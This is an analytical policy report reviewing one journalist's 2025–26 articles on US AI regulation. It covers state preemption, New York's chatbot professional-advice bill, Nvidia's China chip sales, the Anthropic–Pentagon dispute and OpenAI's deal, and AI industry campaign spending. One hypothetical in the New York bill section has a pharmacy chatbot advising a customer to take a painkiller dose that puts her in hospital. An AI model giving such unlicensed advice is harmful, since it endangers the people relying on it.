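By September, Senate negotiators were offering more in return for preemption, which had been proposed a little over a year earlier with nothing in exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws but would also give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the government block unsafe models. The draft goes well beyond SB 53, and in one respect beyond SB 1047, which didn't require the government's permission for a release.

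Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from that month, covers three major proposals on frontier AI, including Trahan's. None of the three would override stronger state laws. State AI laws therefore stay in force unless a court blocks them or the states repeal or weaken them.

Any future compromise will probably exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as ordinary consumer protection laws. But in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI found no cases that shed much light on what that phrase would mean for AI preemption, and it expects that courts may take years to settle the question.

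### New York's chatbot bill

The second Sullivan article, *New York lawmakers want AI chatbots to stop pretending to be doctors or lawyers* (March 6, 2026), is about the kind of law that preemption would put at risk. Senate Bill S7263 covers fifteen fields. Ten are in health and care: medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, psychology and social work. The other five are law, engineering, land surveying, geology and architecture.

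The bill would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give a substantive answer that would count as practicing one of these professions without a license if a person gave it, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with her blood pressure medicine. The chatbot tells her to take a particular dose, and she ends up in the hospital. She could sue the chain if an unlicensed shop assistant could not lawfully have given her that advice.

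The chain would have to tell her clearly that she was talking to an AI system, but doing so wouldn't protect the chain in court. This makes sense if the harm comes from bad advice, because a customer who knows she is talking to software can still take the wrong dose. Disclosure would be a much better defense if the only problem were chatbots posing as humans.

She could recover her actual damages, but her lawyers' fees only if the violation was willful, according to the same analysis on Mondaq. That limits who will sue. Someone with a large hospital bill may find a lawyer, but someone who lost $300 by following bad advice about a lease probably won't.

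Sullivan's headline describes the bill less accurately than the line below it, which refers to a ban on professional advice from AI. The bill's official summary also refers to a chatbot "impersonating" professionals, but a chatbot could break the proposed law without claiming to be a doctor. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* argues that this breadth invites opportunistic lawsuits and serious First Amendment challenges. It recommends a narrower law against false claims, such as that a chatbot has a license or that a human professional has reviewed its answer. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but it would not help the pharmacy customer, because nobody deceived them.

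### Other states, and the move toward liability

The four state laws that Sullivan compares with S7263 in Fast Company mainly concern healthcare. The table adds who enforces each one.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York S7263 (not enacted) | Chatbots that give substantive advice in fifteen professions | People who were harmed, by suing |
| California AB 489 | AI systems that present their information as coming from licensed health professionals | State healthcare boards |
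| Nevada AB 406 | Advertising or operating AI systems designed to give professional mental healthcare; how licensed professionals use AI | State officials, through fines |
| Illinois HB 1806 | AI therapy without a licensed professional; therapists who use AI to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients | State officials, through fines |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI and follow other restrictions | State officials, through fines |

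Sullivan's larger claim is that lawmakers are moving from transparency toward liability. He makes it carefully, writing only that they are "beginning to explore" it. The New York bill supports this claim more than the table does. None of the four enacted laws relies on lawsuits by the people harmed. Nevada and Illinois went straight to prohibition, which is neither transparency nor liability in his sense, and Utah's law still depends partly on disclosure. SB 53, which California passed only months earlier, is also mainly a transparency law.

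Other bills take a similar approach. New Hampshire's SB640 would ban AI from providing services that require a professional license but wouldn't let individuals sue, according to Dechert. Virginia's HB 669 would have let individuals sue, but legislators tabled it in committee. In Congress, the CHATBOT Act, which the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin announced in *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026), targets impersonation in medicine, law and finance. Dechert also points out that companies can already face legal action under older law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay stop claiming that its AI service "operates like a human lawyer". This partly supports the view that general laws are enough, at least when a company makes a false claim about its product.

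S7263 also exempts some of the companies that Sullivan's readers would most expect it to cover. It defines a proprietor as anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but excludes developers that only license their technology to others. In the example above, the pharmacy chain would be liable, but not the company that trained the model, even if the error came from the model. According to the Bloomberg Government piece, this is a basic misunderstanding, because the developer often controls the training and safety measures.

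The objection is right about the pharmacy, but ChatGPT is a poor example of what the bill exempts, because OpenAI operates it and would be the proprietor whenever someone used it directly. There is also a reasonable case for the exemption. The pharmacy chose to offer medical answers, could have limited the chatbot to store hours and refills, and dealt with the customer directly. It could also try to recover its losses from the developer by contract, and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* advises companies to define each party's responsibilities in those contracts. A large pharmacy chain might get a leading AI developer to agree to cover its losses, but a three-person legal startup almost certainly couldn't, and it would bear the risk of a model that it can't inspect or retrain. So the liability Sullivan describes would fall on the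 big developers for their own chatbots and on much smaller companies for many of the rest.

Sullivan's article doesn't mention that the bill had already come close to a floor vote once. Open States' *S 7263* (2025) shows that it reached its third reading, the last stage before a floor vote, on May 7, 2025, and went to the Senate Rules Committee that June. In 2026, the bill returned to third reading, and senators amended it and sent it to Rules again on June 5, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends on December 31, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

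## How AI companies deal with Washington

AI companies want more from the federal government than protection from state laws. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, needs permission to sell its best products in China, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to the military. Sullivan wrote seven articles about the industry's relations with the Trump administration between December 2025 and March 2026.

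### Nvidia's chips and China

Since 2022, American companies have needed a Commerce Department license to sell their most powerful AI chips in China, a rule meant to slow China's military and AI research. Under the rule, a chip's score is its speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Chips that score 4,800 or more generally need a license. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. SiliconANGLE (2025) explained that Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20, to get around the rule. The H20 scores about 2,400.

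In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20 as well. It relented after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced it would resume applying for H20 licenses. Rhodium Group, a research firm, judged that Nvidia had gone "from being the chief target to the chief influencer" of American technology controls.

Huang returned to Washington in early December for closed-door meetings with Trump and Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren complained that he wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret rather than explain himself" (Brown, 2025) and asked him to testify in public. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China.

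Sullivan described the terms for Nvidia's chip sales to China in *Nvidia's Washington charm offensive has paid off big* (December 10, 2025). The chips would pass through the United States for a security review, and the government would take 25% of the sales, up from 15% under the earlier H20 arrangement. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off-limits. Sullivan concluded that Trump considers business with China fine "under the right, lucrative conditions".

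The administration did have a strategic argument. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted American chips to compete in China with those of Huawei, the country's leading chip designer. Fortune (2025) reported the decision along with the objection that better chips help China catch up in AI. Sullivan pointed out that the two countries are also racing to apply AI in defense. The 25% share doesn't reduce that risk, and a security review in the United States can't control what a buyer does with a chip once it reaches China.

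Sacks's plan also needed Chinese companies to buy the chips, and a day later Sullivan reported in *After Nvidia's White House 'coup,' China may not be buying* (December 11, 2025) that they might not. President Xi Jinping had already told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and Beijing was now reportedly planning to let only a few trusted companies and research organizations import the H200. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted to place orders but were waiting for their government's decision. By December 12 Sacks was complaining, "They're rejecting our chips", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

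Trump cleared H200 shipments in January 2026, but Nvidia had not sold any of the chips in China by mid-May, when Huang joined the president's trip to Beijing, Semafor reported. The lobbying had "paid off big" only in that Nvidia got the policy it wanted. Sullivan's follow-up was the better guide to what happened next.

### "An industry captured by Trump"

Nvidia and other technology companies were courting the president. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described their method as spending record amounts, visiting the White House and flattering Trump as often as possible. A week later, on January 29, Fast Company published Sullivan's article on technology executives and the Minneapolis shootings. Its headline described Trump as capturing the industry, a reversal of the usual meaning of "capture," in which an industry controls the officials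 who are supposed to regulate it.

Sullivan's evidence was mostly that tech leaders had said nothing about the killings. According to the passages in Briefly, they included Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Apple's Tim Cook attended a White House screening of an Amazon-funded documentary about Melania Trump on the day Customs and Border Protection personnel shot and killed Alex Pretti. Cook later called for "de-escalation". Sullivan's article wrongly attributes Pretti's killing to ICE.

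This shows that the executives were cautious, but not what they were afraid of. A CNBC survey reported by Fortune (2026) asked executives for their reasons, and nearly 20% said they were worried about a backlash from the administration. Only 34 of the 550 executives replied, so that is about six people. The Star's *As tech chiefs woo Trump, Silicon Valley seethes over Minneapolis shootings* (2026) reports that more than 60 large Minnesota companies had signed a public letter calling for calm, so speaking out was possible, at least in a group.

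The word "industry" is also too broad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the events a "horror", and the company said it had no contracts with ICE. According to Briefly's summary of Sullivan's article, the leaders of AI companies were the most outspoken. The charge fits the older technology giants better than it fits Anthropic, which was openly fighting with the Pentagon within a month.

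### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a $200 million contract that barred the military from using Claude to control autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful purposes." Sullivan reported in *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (February 26, 2026) that Hegseth summoned Amodei on a Tuesday and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree.

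Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force Anthropic to supply its models without guardrails. His other threat was to declare the models a "supply chain risk" and direct government suppliers to stop using them. The threats don't fit together well, since the first implies that Claude is essential to the military and the second that it is too dangerous to use.

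The request for "all lawful purposes" is broader than it sounds, because the law allows a good deal. For example, federal agencies have bought Americans' phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. In a statement Anthropic published during the dispute, Amodei warned that AI can turn scattered, individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and can do it for huge numbers of people at once.

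His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that weapons that select and attack targets without a human "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

Sullivan's article is more sympathetic to Anthropic than its headline. He notes that government officials had agreed to the contract's limits, writes that "Amodei is right" and calls the company's stand "laudable". But he has doubts about the future, because drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks leave less time to respond. Military leaders often say that the side with the shorter "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and destroying it, will win. A human reviewer, often a government lawyer, slows that chain down. Sullivan expects that the United States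 may have to remove the reviewer to keep up with its adversaries.

That is a plausible forecast but a weak objection to Anthropic, because Amodei had largely conceded it. A refusal based on reliability can end when the models improve. The argument from speed is also most convincing for jobs such as shooting down a missile, which automatic guns on warships have been able to do since the 1980s without a language model. Anthropic's position was also broadly in line with that of diplomats. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) points out that some human judgment over the use of force has been a guiding principle of international weapons talks for a decade.

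The Pentagon's main reply, written by its spokesman, Sean Parnell, was that it "will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of having a "God-complex". Parnell has a serious point, since voters can't remove a contractor who vetoes a military operation. But the Pentagon had signed the contract, and a customer who comes to dislike a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else without telling other companies to drop the supplier too.

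### The blacklisting and OpenAI's deal

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's last offer, saying that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", but talks continued. A source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that on Friday, February 27, Michael was on the phone suggesting that Anthropic allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans when Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. If that account is right, surveillance was still blocking a deal at the end, though Sullivan's article the day before had concentrated on weapons. Anthropic said it would challenge Hegseth's declaration in court.

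*OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Sullivan's March 5 article makes a small error in dating the announcement to the day after Anthropic's deadline. The correct timing slightly strengthens his case against Altman, because it left OpenAI even less time to negotiate.

Altman wrote that the agreement included two of OpenAI's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* complained that the company offered no proof of this. Even if the contract matches Altman's wording exactly, that wording doesn't require a human to approve each strike, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

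The deal also caused trouble for OpenAI. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist there, posted that he didn't think it "was worth it", according to Nolan (2026), and protesters chalked criticism on the sidewalk outside its offices. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good". Meanwhile, Claude rose to No. 1 on the app stores, which was the subject of Sullivan's March 3 article.

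Altman said in his defense that he had been trying to calm the dispute and "avoid a much worse outcome", though he accepted that the result looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He also suggested that Anthropic had wanted more operational control than OpenAI did. He then promised to add contract terms that would rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and stop intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026).

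Altman had described the new language as rooted in existing law, and Sullivan asked whether surveillance that existing law already permits wasn't exactly what Anthropic had objected to. This is the best point in Fast Company's March 5 article, and it doesn't depend on guessing what the contract contained. A promise to obey the law adds little for someone worried about what the law allows. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is a more substantial concession, because it limits who can use the models even where the law would permit others to.

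Sullivan's two main articles on the dispute make different but compatible points. In February he thought Anthropic's refusal might not survive the demands of modern war. A week later, in March, he criticized OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the military, but his complaint was about Altman's candor. Someone can think that autonomous weapons are coming and still want an honest account of what a company has agreed to. Sullivan did not explain how a company that shares his forecast should act. Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability was one answer.

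By March 11, according to QOSHE's summary, Sullivan was reporting that top researchers and major technology companies were backing Anthropic. Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump has captured the industry. The companies had a commercial reason to object this time, since any of them could be the next supplier to disagree with the Pentagon over a contract.

Relations then improved for a while. Amodei attended a White House meeting on April 17 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026), as the administration sought wider access to Anthropic's new Mythos model. Both sides described the meeting warmly, but relations were hostile again by late June. During a dispute over export controls, anonymous officials told reporters that Amodei had been unavailable when the White House called. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone within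 75 minutes, according to Fortune (2026).

### Lobbying and campaign money since March 2026

No article by Sullivan dated after about March 19, 2026 was found, including on campaign money or the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress. Other reporters' work shows that the companies' positions kept changing.

In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Semafor's sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had talked the White House out of it and that OpenAI had supported the order. Musk called a similar Washington Post account false, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterward, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Fortune reported that Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, without a ceremony.

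OpenAI then asked the government to go further. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was acting out of both real concern and self-interest, since mandatory reviews would favor rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Critics had said much the same about Altman's licensing proposal in 2023.

The review was also less voluntary than advertised. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had created a licensing system in practice. The administration had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. If so, companies were now subject to something close to the power Altman once asked Congress to create, but no statute defined its limits.

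The industry was also spending heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. The table draws on Tech Brew (2026), WYSU (2026), Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) and Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

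| Group | Large donations from AI companies and investors | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; $25 million from the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Against stricter rules for AI companies |
| Public First Action, a nonprofit with allied super PACs | $40 million from Anthropic, in two donations | Against blocking state laws without adequate federal safeguards |
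| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million from Meta | Against state AI bills it considers onerous |

OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC. That is compatible with Brockman's donation, which came from him and his wife. Calling Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC would be misleading, particularly after OpenAI backed an order that would have increased oversight, but voters could understandably miss the distinction.

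The two camps opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's safety law for frontier models, had $19 million in support from groups that favor stronger AI safety rules, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him (Fortune, 2026). Micah Lasher, whom neither side had spent heavily to elect, beat Bores and told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Fast Company covered Bores's campaign in *Why is the AI industry scared of this Palantir alum*, but that article isn't in Sullivan's listing.

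In September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

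Anthropic had been urging Congress to pass binding rules since June. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their tests. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

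The numbers resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would instead use them to set the point at which the government may step in, and the word "imminent" sets that point very late. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might not qualify for intervention until a particular person was close to using it.

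AI companies could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Credit-rating agencies were paid on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis, but they still knew which clients might take their business elsewhere.

Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic defended the bill by saying it matched proposals the company had been making publicly for months. The bill's preemption of state laws was the hardest part to defend, because Anthropic had funded Public First Action partly to protect those laws until Congress passed adequate safeguards. Proposing preemption is consistent with that goal only if the bill's safeguards are adequate.
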